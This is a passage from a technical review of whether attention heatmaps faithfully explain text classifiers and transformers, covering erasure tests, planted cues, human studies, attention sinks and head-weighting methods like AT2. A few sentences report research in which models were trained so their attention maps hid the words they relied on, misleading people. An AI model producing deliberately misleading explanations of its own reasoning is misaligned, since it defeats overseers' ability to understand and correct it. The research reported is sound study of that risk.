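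However, a vector can reveal the output without contributing to it. If the encoder copies information about "slow" into the vector for "film", that vector predicts the output well even when its attention weight is zero. The method also combines all texts before comparing the ranks, so it cannot show whether the heatmap for any one text is right. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, it covers only the hidden vectors and does not establish which words they represent.

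They also applied the measure to trained adversaries, whose τ was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower than that of ordinary models, and concluded that attention is robust to such manipulation. On news articles, the adversary's attention differed from the original by a JSD of 0.66, close to the maximum. Each network may attend to its own most informative vectors, which would make both heatmaps reasonable. Or the measure may be too lenient to distinguish a good heatmap from a bad one.

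### Planted cues

A researcher can test explanations against a known answer by adding a marker word to every positive training review and to no negative one. If removing the marker changes the trained model's prediction, the model relies on the marker, and a faithful list of important words must include it. This removal test is necessary because a model may not use the marker when the reviews contain other evidence.

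Pruthi and colleagues (2020), whose work Bibal and colleagues describe, came close to this design. They trained classifiers on gender-biased data, so that the predictions relied heavily on words such as pronouns, and penalised attention to those words during training. The models still used the words, but the attention maps no longer showed them. This proves that an attention map can omit a word known to matter, but not how often this happens without such a penalty.

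Bai and colleagues (2021), also covered in Bibal and colleagues' survey, studied the opposite case. Random tokens such as A, B and C, added to every document, contain no useful information about the label. Attention may still give some of them high weights, because during training their vectors come to resemble those of words like "good". A heatmap that highlights such a token may look absurd but still be accurate, since a token that is useless in the data can still affect the trained model's output. The only way to find out whether it does is to remove the token from the input and see if the output changes.

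Saliency methods also fail some tests of this kind. According to Neely and colleagues, Camburu and colleagues (2019) found that LIME and SHAP tend to select a token that contributes nothing to the prediction as the most relevant. This is another reason not to use these methods as the standard for judging attention.

A BiLSTM can move a planted word's signal to a neighbouring position, so the researcher has to decide in advance whether the heatmap should identify the word or the hidden vector that carries its signal. Missing a planted cue is a serious failure for a heatmap, but highlighting one is only a modest success, because planted cues are simpler than most real evidence.

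### What the tests assume

In all these tests, researchers draw conclusions about a model's computation from limited observations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) identify three assumptions behind such conclusions. The model assumption, which underlies the use of a trained adversary, is that two models with the same predictions also have the same reasoning. The prediction assumption is that one model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and each contributes independently.

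Bibal and colleagues use these assumptions to explain the original disagreement. Jain and Wallace's comparison of different explanations for the same decision depends on the prediction assumption. Wiegreffe and Pinter's criticism and AtteFa both fall under the model assumption.

Researchers can test these assumptions. They can erase two words separately and then together to see whether the words contribute independently. They can also easily construct a case where the model assumption fails. If two planted words always occur together, one network can use the first and another the second, and their predictions will match on every text.

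Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, and that researchers should ask how much a given use requires. But the existing scores have no common scale, so a win rate of 77%, a comprehensiveness of 0.129 and an AtteFa of 0.38 cannot be compared, and a vendor could call almost any heatmap partly faithful. Degrees of faithfulness become useful when a particular use sets the threshold. For instance, a hospital might require the highlighted words to beat random ones in 95% of its patients' notes, both when words are deleted and when they are replaced.

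Grimsley and colleagues (2020) reject causal tests of attention altogether, writing that "attention weights alone cannot be used as causal explanation for model behavior" (quoted in Bibal and colleagues). They argue that nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the model, and recommend non-causal explanations, such as mathematical ones.

Hase and colleagues' point about erasure suggests the best reply to Grimsley and colleagues. In one trained model, a researcher can hold the hidden vectors and the output layer fixed and change only the weights, so any change in the output is an effect of the weights. In "slow lovely film", for example, moving the weight of 0.8 from "slow" to "film" raises the logit by 0.7. Grimsley and colleagues are still right that the weights alone do not explain the output, because the size of that effect also depends on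 the token scores, which a heatmap does not show.

Swapping a trained model's attention weights shows how its trained output layer responds to different weights, which is a fact about the original model. Ju and colleagues (2021) deny that a model with manipulated attention is still a trained model, and they call the manipulation meaningless. But the swap can be informative even if training would never produce those weights, just as engineers can learn what a component does by replacing it, even if the resulting machine isn't one anyone would sell.

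The objection is weakest when the output layer is linear, because the token scores then determine exactly what the layer outputs for any set of weights. If non-linear layers follow the attention, as in a transformer, swapped weights can give those layers inputs unlike any they received in training. The objection is then as strong as the one against deleting words.

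## Whether attention maps help people

Researchers can test whether a heatmap is faithful without showing it to anyone. To find out whether heatmaps help people, researchers have measured whether raters find them convincing, whether they highlight the same words that people mark or look at, and whether they improve people's performance on a task. A good result on one of these measures is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

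### Ratings and preferences

Vashishth and colleagues asked annotators to judge heatmaps from two tasks, rating film reviews and answering questions about bAbI stories. For each task, they mixed 100 examples showing the model's own attention weights with 100 whose weights they had randomly shuffled. The annotators decided whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the model's prediction.

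| | Film reviews, own weights | Film reviews, shuffled | bAbI, own weights | bAbI, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top words judged relevant | 84% | 12% | 98.5% | 22% |
| Prediction correct | 91% | 84% | 98% | 24% |

The annotators agreed closely. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.84 for the reviews and 0.82 for the stories. The shuffled examples probably raised agreement, because three random words are easy to dismiss.

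The ratings show that learned attention usually falls on words that people consider relevant, but not that people can recognise a faithful heatmap. In the shuffled examples, the model computed its output with the shuffled weights, so those heatmaps showed the weights in use as accurately as the others did. Annotators still rejected 88% of the shuffled heatmaps for film reviews, because they were judging the words and could not see the computation.

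Attention weights have no sign, so a word that annotators judge relevant may have counted against the prediction. In a review that praised a film but regretted that it wasn't available on home video, the highest weights were on "great", "too" and "bad".

Mohankumar and colleagues instead asked annotators to compare heatmaps from an ordinary LSTM and from their diversity LSTM, which they had trained to keep its hidden vectors distinct. Annotators chose which heatmap was better overall, which highlighted all the necessary words (completeness), and which highlighted only important words (correctness). The table gives the percentage of choices that favoured the diversity LSTM.

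| Task | Overall | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 72.3 | 64.9 | 89.5 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 62.2 | 67.7 | 61.1 |
| Duplicate questions | 88.4 | 88.2 | 92.1 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 99.0 | 95.8 | 99.0 |

The study used 200 examples per task and 15 annotators, all computer science graduates. Three of them judged each example, and the majority decided. Annotators could skip an example if they had no clear preference. Mohankumar and colleagues report no agreement coefficient, so it is unclear how many majorities were two to one.

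Annotators can prefer one heatmap to another even when neither is good. On Yelp, the ordinary LSTM put more than a quarter of its attention on punctuation, so another model could easily beat it on correctness. On SNLI, annotators preferred the diversity LSTM even though its attention agreed less with gradients than the ordinary LSTM's did.

### Human highlights and eye movements

Researchers can also have people mark the important words before they see any heatmap. According to Bibal and colleagues, Sen and colleagues (2020) did this for a text classification task. The annotators agreed about 70% of the time. Attention in models with bidirectional recurrent encoders matched the annotators' highlights fairly well, especially on words they agreed were important. Since people disagree about the other words, no heatmap could match everyone's highlights.

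Eye tracking records where people look instead of asking them for a judgment. Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, tracked the eye movements of 23 people as they read film plots of about 200 to 250 words and answered questions about them. They turned the time spent looking at each word into a distribution over the plot's words and measured its KL divergence from the models' attention weights. The models were LSTMs, convolutional networks (CNNs) and XLNet, a pretrained transformer, with nine of each type.

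They also counted how many of the nine models answered correctly for each of 32 plots. A negative correlation in the table means more models were right on plots where their attention was closer to the readers' gaze.

| Model type | Accuracy | Correlation between divergence from gaze and number of correct models |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.4% | −0.73 |
| CNN | 82.6% | −0.72 |
| XLNet | 91.0% | −0.16 (not significant) |

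The strong correlations are less informative than they look because Sood and colleagues deliberately chose 16 plots on which most LSTM and CNN models had failed and 16 on which most had succeeded. The correlations therefore largely compare hard plots with easy ones, and people may read hard plots differently. Nearly all the XLNet models answered correctly, which left almost no variation in accuracy to correlate with attention. The comparison between model types is more useful. XLNet was the most accurate, yet its attention was significantly further from human gaze than the LSTM's, so a model does not need human-like attention to answer well.

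Gaze is also an imperfect record of importance. Readers look longer at rare words and at the ends of sentences, where they put the meaning together. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) treats gaze as a sign of importance in sentiment classification and concludes that additive attention, like human readers, focuses on important words. This finding supports the plausibility of additive-attention heatmaps, but readers' eye movements don't show what the model computed.

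### Teaching a student to imitate the model

If an explanation conveys how a model makes decisions, it should help someone predict the model's future decisions. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a measure. A student, which can be a person or another model, learns to imitate a teacher model from examples of its outputs. Some students also see which words an explanation method highlights in each example. All students then predict the teacher's output on new texts without highlights.

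simulation accuracy = share of new texts on which student and teacher give the same output

value of the explanations = simulation accuracy after training with them − simulation accuracy after training without them

The true labels are not used. Withholding the highlights at test time matters because they could otherwise encode the label, as in the Trojan explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg describe.

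Pruthi and colleagues first checked the measure with people as teachers, using film reviews that annotators had labelled and highlighted. With 600 training reviews, the highlights raised a student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. The more the researchers corrupted the highlights, the less accurate the students became.

In the main experiment, the teacher was a BERT model that classified IMDB reviews with 93.5% accuracy. Each explanation method highlighted the top 10% of words. The students used the highlights in one of two ways. In guided training, a penalty pulled the student's own attention towards the highlighted words. In joint training, the student learned to predict the highlighted words as well as the label. The table gives simulation accuracy in per cent. Layer conductance is a gradient-based method that measures importance at one of the model's inner layers.

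| Highlights | BERT student, guided, 2,000 reviews | BERT student, joint, 8,000 reviews | BiLSTM with attention, guided, 2,000 reviews | BiLSTM without attention, joint, 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 94.9 | 82.1 | 85.1 |
| Random words | 92.4 | 94.5 | 82.2 | 86.4 |
| Code for the label | 88.3 | 93.8 | 72.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 92.6 | 95.0 | 83.7 | 87.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6 | 95.2 | 85.5 | 87.3 |
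| Layer conductance | 93.5 | 94.7 | 85.5 | 87.4 |
| Attention | 95.2 | 96.6 | 84.6 | 88.3 |

Attention did best in three of these four settings. In the first, it cut the student's disagreements with the teacher by about a third, from 7.4% to 4.8% of reviews. Attention also did best with a BiLSTM student that has no attention layer, which suggests that its advantage doesn't depend on guided training adjusting the student's attention. The ranking of methods barely changed when Pruthi and colleagues varied the size and training settings of the BiLSTM students.

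The largest gain from attention highlights, 7 points, calls for more caution. They raised the accuracy of the BiLSTM without attention from 71.1% to 78.1% when it had only 4,000 reviews to learn from, but random highlights raised it to 75.8% and the code for the label raised it to 77.4%. The last two gains were not statistically significant because the results varied too much. Much of the gain from attention highlights may still have come from having a second task to learn rather than from what the highlights contained.

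A good score on this measure does not establish faithfulness either. The teacher was right about 93.5% of the reviews, so a student could imitate it well just by learning to recognise sentiment. Highlights on words such as "dreadful" would help it do so even if the teacher had relied on something else. LIME had the best scores for the same teacher on two erasure tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but was among the least helpful methods for the students. Testing the students separately on reviews that the teacher misclassified would show whether they had learned to imitate the teacher or only to recognise sentiment.

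Pruthi and colleagues repeated the experiment with people and included reviews that the teacher had misclassified. They divided 30 crowdworkers into three groups and showed each worker 40 reviews with highlights and the teacher's predictions. The workers then guessed the teacher's output on 20 new reviews without highlights. The teacher had misclassified half of the reviews in the study, so a worker who judged the sentiment of every review correctly would match it only about half the time.

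| Highlights chosen by | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| LIME | 68% |
| Attention | 69% |
| Random choice | 75% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and with about ten workers per group, the study could have detected only a large effect. It also had no group without highlights, so it cannot show whether any highlighting helped. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that people cannot learn a model's behaviour from a few fixed examples, and they suggest letting people query the model with their own texts. An earlier study they cite, which trained people on 16 or 32 examples, also found no significant differences between explanation methods.

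Attention helped machine students but has not been shown to help people. A machine student can learn a weak pattern from thousands of highlighted reviews, whereas a doctor or content moderator may see only a few dozen heatmaps before having to rely on them.

### Student models in machine translation

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues apply a related idea to translation in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (March 2026). They took maps from a trained teacher model showing how strongly each source word influenced each word of the translation. They then trained smaller student models from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs per language and built the maps into the students' attention.

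The table gives the students' BLEU scores for translation into English. For these scores, the researchers multiplied the attention scores in the student's encoder by the map, which worked better than adding the two, averaging them or replacing the attention scores with the map. The teacher was Marian-MT, a translation transformer. Value zeroing replaces the vector that a token contributes to the attention average with zeros and measures how much the result changes.

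| Map from the teacher | From German | From French | From Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| Grad-SHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 |

Random maps lowered the scores by 2 to 3 points. When the students had to reproduce the teacher's own translations instead of human ones, attention again raised BLEU substantially, from 54.6 to 75.4 for German. Attention was less helpful with mBART, a larger multilingual teacher that put most of its attention on the last source token. For German, the student then scored 39.0 with attention and 51.4 with value zeroing.

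These gains are much larger than those in the review experiment, but the students received a map for every test sentence, an advantage that Pruthi and colleagues had ruled out. The researchers had computed each map from the translation that the student was supposed to produce, so the map can reveal the word order of the answer. The random maps do not rule out this leak, because they contain no information about the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call the setting an oracle and use the scores only to compare explanation methods.

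Even that comparison may favour attention. The researchers trained another transformer to reconstruct each method's maps and found that the maps it reconstructed best helped the students most. For the three most important source words per translated word, reconstruction accuracy and BLEU had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.97. The measure may therefore give higher scores to maps that a transformer can easily produce, and attention maps come from a transformer. The results also depend on where the map enters the student. When the researchers added attention maps to the part of the student that links the translation to the source, its score for German fell from 25.8 to 16.9.

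### Why a convincing map can still be unfaithful

Suppose a hospital's model predicts pneumonia mainly from the ward name in a patient's notes. A heatmap that highlights "cough" and "fever" would convince most doctors. One that highlights the ward name would look like a mistake to them, even though it is faithful and would reveal the problem. Choosing explanations by how convincing they are would therefore select the wrong heatmap when the model reasons badly.

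Basu and Chakraborty looked for a relationship between plausibility and faithfulness in GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral on an entailment task. They measured plausibility by the overlap between the top 20% of words chosen by an explanation and the words that people had marked:

overlap = number of words in both sets / number of words in either set

They measured faithfulness by their win rate against random words. Across about 400 texts per model, the correlation between the two was below 0.04 in absolute value and not statistically significant for any of the three models.

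With samples of this size, Basu and Chakraborty had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so they could have missed a weaker one. But even a correlation of 0.14 would mean that overlap accounted for only 2% of the variation in win rates. For this task, a heatmap's resemblance to human highlights is practically useless for judging whether it is faithful. The result covers only one task and compares texts within each model, so it doesn't show whether explanation methods that look more plausible on average are also more faithful on average.

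Bibal and colleagues recount that researchers have also trained models whose attention maps misled people about what the models relied on. They still want explanations to be plausible as well as faithful, because users may not be satisfied with a faithful explanation that makes no sense to them. That is a reason to measure both properties, but a high plausibility score is no substitute for testing faithfulness.

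### Maps for search and document review

A defender of attention maps can reply that some uses do not need faithfulness. A medical coder looking for the evidence for a diagnosis in a long discharge summary may want a heatmap only to show where to look. The coder reads the highlighted passage and decides whether it supports the diagnosis. If it does, it does not matter whether the model used that passage. Lawyers searching case files could use heatmaps in the same way.

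This reply is sound as long as people treat the highlights as search results and check the passages themselves. It fails if the coder accepts the model's diagnosis because the highlighted passage looks reasonable. The coder is then using the heatmap as evidence about the model's reasoning, so its faithfulness matters again. Document review software should therefore label the highlights as possibly relevant passages, not as the reasons for a prediction.

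Ratings like those collected by Vashishth and colleagues are not enough to justify using attention heatmaps in document review. Their annotators judged only the three words with the highest weights, so the ratings don't measure how much relevant text the heatmap missed. Missing a relevant passage is a more serious error in document review than highlighting an irrelevant one, because highlights may encourage people to skip everything else.

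Better evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigns reviewers to work with or without the heatmap and measures their speed, their wrong decisions and the relevant passages they miss. The trial should include some documents that the model gets wrong and some with important evidence that the heatmap leaves out. A third group should use keyword search or highlights from a simple model, since attention is worth adding only if it outperforms these simpler tools. Pruthi and colleagues recommend checking explanations with their intended users wherever possible, which here means professional coders or lawyers instead of crowdworkers.

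## Whether the findings carry over to transformers and large language models

Most of the classifiers in the 2019 dispute had one attention layer, directly before the output layer. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention in every layer. The case against reading raw attention weights as an explanation is stronger for transformers, because the weights leave out more of the computation. But researchers can calculate much of what is missing, and some of the resulting methods are good at predicting the effect of removing words.

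### From one heatmap to hundreds

A transformer layer contains several attention heads. Each head computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v for every token. For token i, it applies scaled dot-product scoring and a softmax to the query of i and the keys of the tokens that i can attend to, and uses the resulting weights αᵢⱼ to average their value vectors:

head output at position i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

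In models that generate text, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The layer adds the outputs of its heads to the vector already at each position. This addition is called a residual connection. A feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately, and a second residual connection adds the result to that vector.

BERT's base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention maps for each text. The smallest Llama 3.2 model produces 512. Each map has a separate row of weights for every token. Anyone who wants to show a single heatmap has to pick one head and row or average over many, and the architecture doesn't determine which choice is right.

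One head can also do several unrelated things. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes such a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model. The model processes the year 1776 as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. The head also links the parts of long words and attends from each line break to an earlier one, which helps the model compute line length.

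In a transformer, as in a BiLSTM, the hidden vector at each position also depends on other words in the text. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to measure how sensitive each hidden vector in BERT is to every input token. The token at the same position accounted for a median of 30.6% of this sensitivity after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, a different token had the largest share at 30% of positions. Even so, a learned linear map recovered the original token from 93% of the last layer's vectors. A word can therefore be recovered from the vector at its position even when that vector depends mostly on the rest of the text.

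Luger and colleagues traced a case where this mixing determined the attention. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh" to the name of a Zambian charity and added information about Zambia at the position of "a". A later head, which tends to link places that do not belong together, attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to that "a". A reader who saw only the words under the heatmap would have taken this link for noise. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With other African countries the median was 0.27, so the effect was unusually strong for Ivory Coast.

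Other recent work tries to explain why a head attends where it does. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) breaks attention patterns down into interactions between features, which are interpretable components of the hidden vectors. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) isolates the signals that cause a head to attend to a token.

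### Tracing attention back to the words

An early response to this mixing was to follow attention down through the layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to do so. Both average each layer's attention over its heads to get a map W, and represent the residual connection by adding the identity matrix I, in which every token attends only to itself:

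A = 0.5W + 0.5I

The first method, attention rollout, multiplies these matrices together from the last layer to the first. Suppose a two-layer model reads "slow film". "Film" attends to "slow" with a weight of 0.8 in the first layer and 0.2 in the second, with the remaining weight on itself, while "slow" attends only to itself. Accounting for the residual connection halves the two weights to 0.4 and 0.1. Information from "slow" can reach the final vector for "film" directly in the second layer (0.1 × 1) or through the first layer's vector for "film" (0.9 × 0.4). Rollout adds the two routes and gives "slow" a weight of 0.46, compared with 0.2 in the last layer's heatmap.

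The second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow that can pass. The smallest weight on each route limits the flow along it, so "slow" gets 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, and on DistilBERT applied to film reviews. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between each method's final-layer scores and another measure of importance. Blanking out replaces one word at a time with a marker for an unknown word.

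| Task and measure of importance | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, blanking out | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb number, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Film reviews, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The improvement on the verb task is large, but raw attention in the first layer, where each position still holds only its own word, gets most of it more simply. Its correlation with blanking out was already 0.69. On film reviews, neither method helped much.

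Both methods also leave out the value vectors and give equal weight to attention and the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in models that generate text, both methods would favour early tokens, because later tokens are masked. *AtMan* (2023), which explains predictions by manipulating attention and measuring the effect on the output, found that rollout performed poorly in such models. On a question-answering task, rollout's mean average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's method. The paper dismissed attention flow as requiring too much computation for large language models.

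Researchers still use rollout but interpret it more cautiously. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of how attention passes information along, not as an exact account of how the hidden states evolve.

### Why a large weight can mean a small contribution

In the single-layer classifier, a token contributed its attention weight times its token score to the logit. A head inside a transformer adds the vector αⱼvⱼ instead, so a token's contribution also depends on the size and direction of its value vector. Suppose a head at the position of "film" attends to two tokens, a marker at the start of the text and the word "slow":

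| Token | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value vector | Length of that vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.8 | (−0.25, 0.5) | (−0.2, 0.4) | 0.45 |
| slow | 0.2 | (6, −2) | (1.2, −0.4) | 1.26 |

The head's output is the sum of the two weighted vectors, (1, 0). The start marker gets four times as much attention as "slow", but "slow" adds a vector almost three times as long. The start marker's vector also points slightly away from the output, so it weakens the result.

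Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, accounted for vector size by measuring the length of each weighted vector, ‖αⱼvⱼ‖. Earlier work had found that BERT puts a lot of attention on the separator markers between passages, yet changing that attention barely affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separators' vectors, vⱼ, are short where their weights are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. Common words also tended to have short vectors, although their attention weights were not consistently lower. In a German–English translation model, the lengths of the weighted vectors gave more accurate word alignments than the attention weights did.

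Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction. With o as the output and vⱼ as the value vector after the head's final linear map, they define

cⱼ = (o · αⱼvⱼ) / ‖o‖² = αⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, vⱼ)

The three factors are the attention weight, the relative size of the value vector and its alignment with the output. In the example, their product is 0.8 × 0.56 × (−0.45) = −0.2 for the start marker and 1.2 for "slow". Contribution weights always sum to one, but they can be negative. In a layer with several heads, o is the output of the whole layer, so a head that adds little to it gets small contribution weights.

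Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how much of the variation in Llama 3.1 8B's contribution weights each factor explains. The table gives this share as R², which is 1 for a perfect linear fit.

| Factors multiplied together | First token | All later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight alone | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Relative size alone | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Alignment alone | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Attention weight and relative size | 0.157 | 0.579 |
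| Attention weight and alignment | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative size and alignment | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For later tokens, attention weights explain less than half of the variation, and adding direction improves the fit much more than adding size does. However, this regression only shows how the parts of the formula vary, so it cannot establish that the formula measures importance.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran erasure tests on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ranked tokens within each head, then set to zero, in every layer, the value vectors of either the highest-ranked tokens, to test comprehensiveness, or the lowest-ranked tokens, to test sufficiency. They measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. On maths word problems, contribution weights beat raw attention and two size-corrected versions of it for every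 model and removal rate. Raw attention did worst, and accounting for direction brought the largest improvement. In Llama, ranking by contribution weights also preserved accuracy on language-understanding tests at higher removal rates.

These tests intervene directly on current kinds of models, and they support the criticism of raw attention weights. But the comparison doesn't include a random ranking, so it shows which measure is best but not how good any of them is. The main tests also exclude the tokens for which attention and contribution differ most.

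### Attention sinks

Those tokens are attention sinks, usually at the start of the text, which draw a great deal of attention regardless of their meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token receives an average of 70.8% of the attention but accounts for only 14.2% of the contribution. In the version with 1 billion parameters, the figures are 63.2% and 24.3%. (The paper gives the 3-billion-parameter model exactly the same figures as the largest one, which may be a copying error.)

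A common explanation for heavy attention to uninformative tokens is that the softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one, even when no token is useful. The head can then put its weight on a token with a short value vector, which adds almost nothing to the output. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret BERT's attention to separator tokens this way.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks also actively counteract the influence of irrelevant tokens. In Llama, the first token's value vector tends to point away from those of later tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while later tokens' vectors have a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Without the sink, a little attention spread over many irrelevant tokens would therefore push the output in their shared direction. In the two-token example, the head's output is shortest, at 0.37, when the start marker gets about 94% of the attention,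 compared with 0.56 when the marker gets all of it.

When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vector, perplexity rose steadily. When they allowed the erasure test to remove sinks, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. They count this as a failure of attention weights because sinks carry no meaning. However, an erasure test normally treats a large effect as evidence that a token matters. The high weight overstated how much the sink added to the output, but it did identify a token the model needed. A small contribution to a layer's output therefore does not prove that a token is unimportant.

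Sinks make an uncorrected heatmap nearly useless for showing which words mattered. They can also distort averages. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how attention falls with distance. In the smallest Llama 3.2 model, tokens exactly 100 positions back appeared to get 3.7 times as much attention as tokens 5 positions back, because some of the more distant tokens were at the start of the text.

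### Weights that the output cannot identify

Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text is long enough, infinitely many sets of attention weights give a transformer head exactly the same output. The dimension calculation is the same as for a pooled vector. BERT's value vectors each have 64 numbers, so for a text of 512 tokens, the weights can vary in at least 447 dimensions without changing the head's output.

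Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output, and call the remainder effective attention. It equals raw attention in texts of fewer than 64 tokens, but the two diverge as texts get longer. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaks on the separators but effective attention does not, which agrees with the finding that separators have short vectors. Effective attention can be negative and need not sum to one, but *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version, called efficient attention, that remains a probability distribution.

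*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof treats the weights as numbers that can be chosen freely, whereas a real head has to compute them from queries and keys. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to detached weights is similar. The size of a trained head's key vectors limits which alternative weights it can produce, but this limit doesn't make the heatmap the only one consistent with the head's output.

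### Changing attention and watching the behaviour

Dangal and Shakya also tested whether giving more attention to function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) changes what a language model does. They suspected that these tokens help models carry context across a sentence, so they added a constant to the tokens' attention scores in every head and layer of four small models.

Dangal and Shakya first checked that the intervention had moved attention. With the largest constant, the mean attention to function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama 3.2 1B. These are relative increases of 16% and 24% in weights that were small to begin with. They did not check longer distances, where they expected the most benefit.

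If the idea was right, the models should have lost less context with distance. GPT-2 and Llama 1B showed no significant improvement. Llama 3B got worse by up to 5 percentage points, though it was tested with only two random seeds. OPT improved by up to 2.8 points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect near zero.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's processing and does not control it. They think function tokens matter through what their hidden vectors contain. As evidence, they report that inserting a comma at a clause boundary lowered the target word's probability less than inserting a random word did. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the drop was 0.007 for the comma and 0.029 for the random word. But they inserted the random words at random positions, so position may explain part of the difference.

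The experiment is good evidence against the particular prediction it tested, but weaker evidence about attention in general. If function words have short value vectors in these models, as common words do in BERT, extra attention to them would add little to any head's output. Intervening on the words that carry the needed information might have a much larger effect.

Another of Dangal and Shakya's arguments doesn't fit their own figures. In a test of recalling one fact among four, OPT put the right name first in 84.0% of trials at 80 tokens, compared with 58.5% for Llama 1B. Llama's attention declines more steeply than OPT's, so the decline would predict a worse score for Llama, yet Dangal and Shakya say it would predict the opposite.

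Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found a correlation that is easy to read too much into. They gave ten language models prompts such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, but models often answered no when X was false. All ten put a larger share of their attention on the false claim when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. The difference was significant in nine, even after allowing for the claim's length.

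Attention to the claim correlated with the mistake in every model. To test whether this attention causes the mistake, Nguyen and Salim lowered the attention from the answer to the claim. The intervention clearly reduced mistakes only in Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 82.4%, while accuracy at judging whether the claims were true fell only from 80.7% to 79.6%. In Qwen 3.5 9B, the gain was 1 point and within the margin of error. The other eight models showed smaller, mixed or no effects.

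Both the extra attention and the wrong answer could result from the model checking whether the claim is true. When the prompt forbade fact-checking, average accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for verbs such as "believe" and "think". The suppression test also changed every head at once, so it might have missed an effect that depended on only a few heads.

### Learning how much each head counts

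Averaging over heads assumes that they are all equally informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, replace this assumption with a coefficient for each head. Their method, AT2, scores how much a word or sentence s in the prompt influenced a generated response:

score(s) = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ · Aₗₕ(s)

Aₗₕ(s) is the attention from head h in layer l to s, averaged over the tokens of the response. For each of 2,000 examples, they hid a random half of the input tokens 32 times and recorded the probability that the model would still give the original response. They converted these probabilities to logits so that saturation wouldn't hide the effects, then chose the coefficients θ whose scores best predicted those effects.

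One example in the work on AT2 pairs a report of an American football game with a question about the shortest field goal. One head in the language model Phi-3.5-mini attends to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the answer. Other heads attend to seemingly unrelated text, and the attention averaged over all heads is highest on an arbitrary token. AT2's scores are high for the tokens related to the answer.

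In tests on summaries, answers to questions and a DeepSeek model's written reasoning, AT2 predicted the effect of hiding parts of the input better than averaged attention or gradients did. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many trials for each response, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. Once trained, AT2 takes less than half as long as one run of the language model, whereas the separate linear models need at least 32 runs to predict as well. Coefficients learned from a general data set worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

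Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to remove unimportant passages before a model answered a question. This improved the answers more than using averaged attention to choose the passages, which is evidence that AT2's scores are useful.

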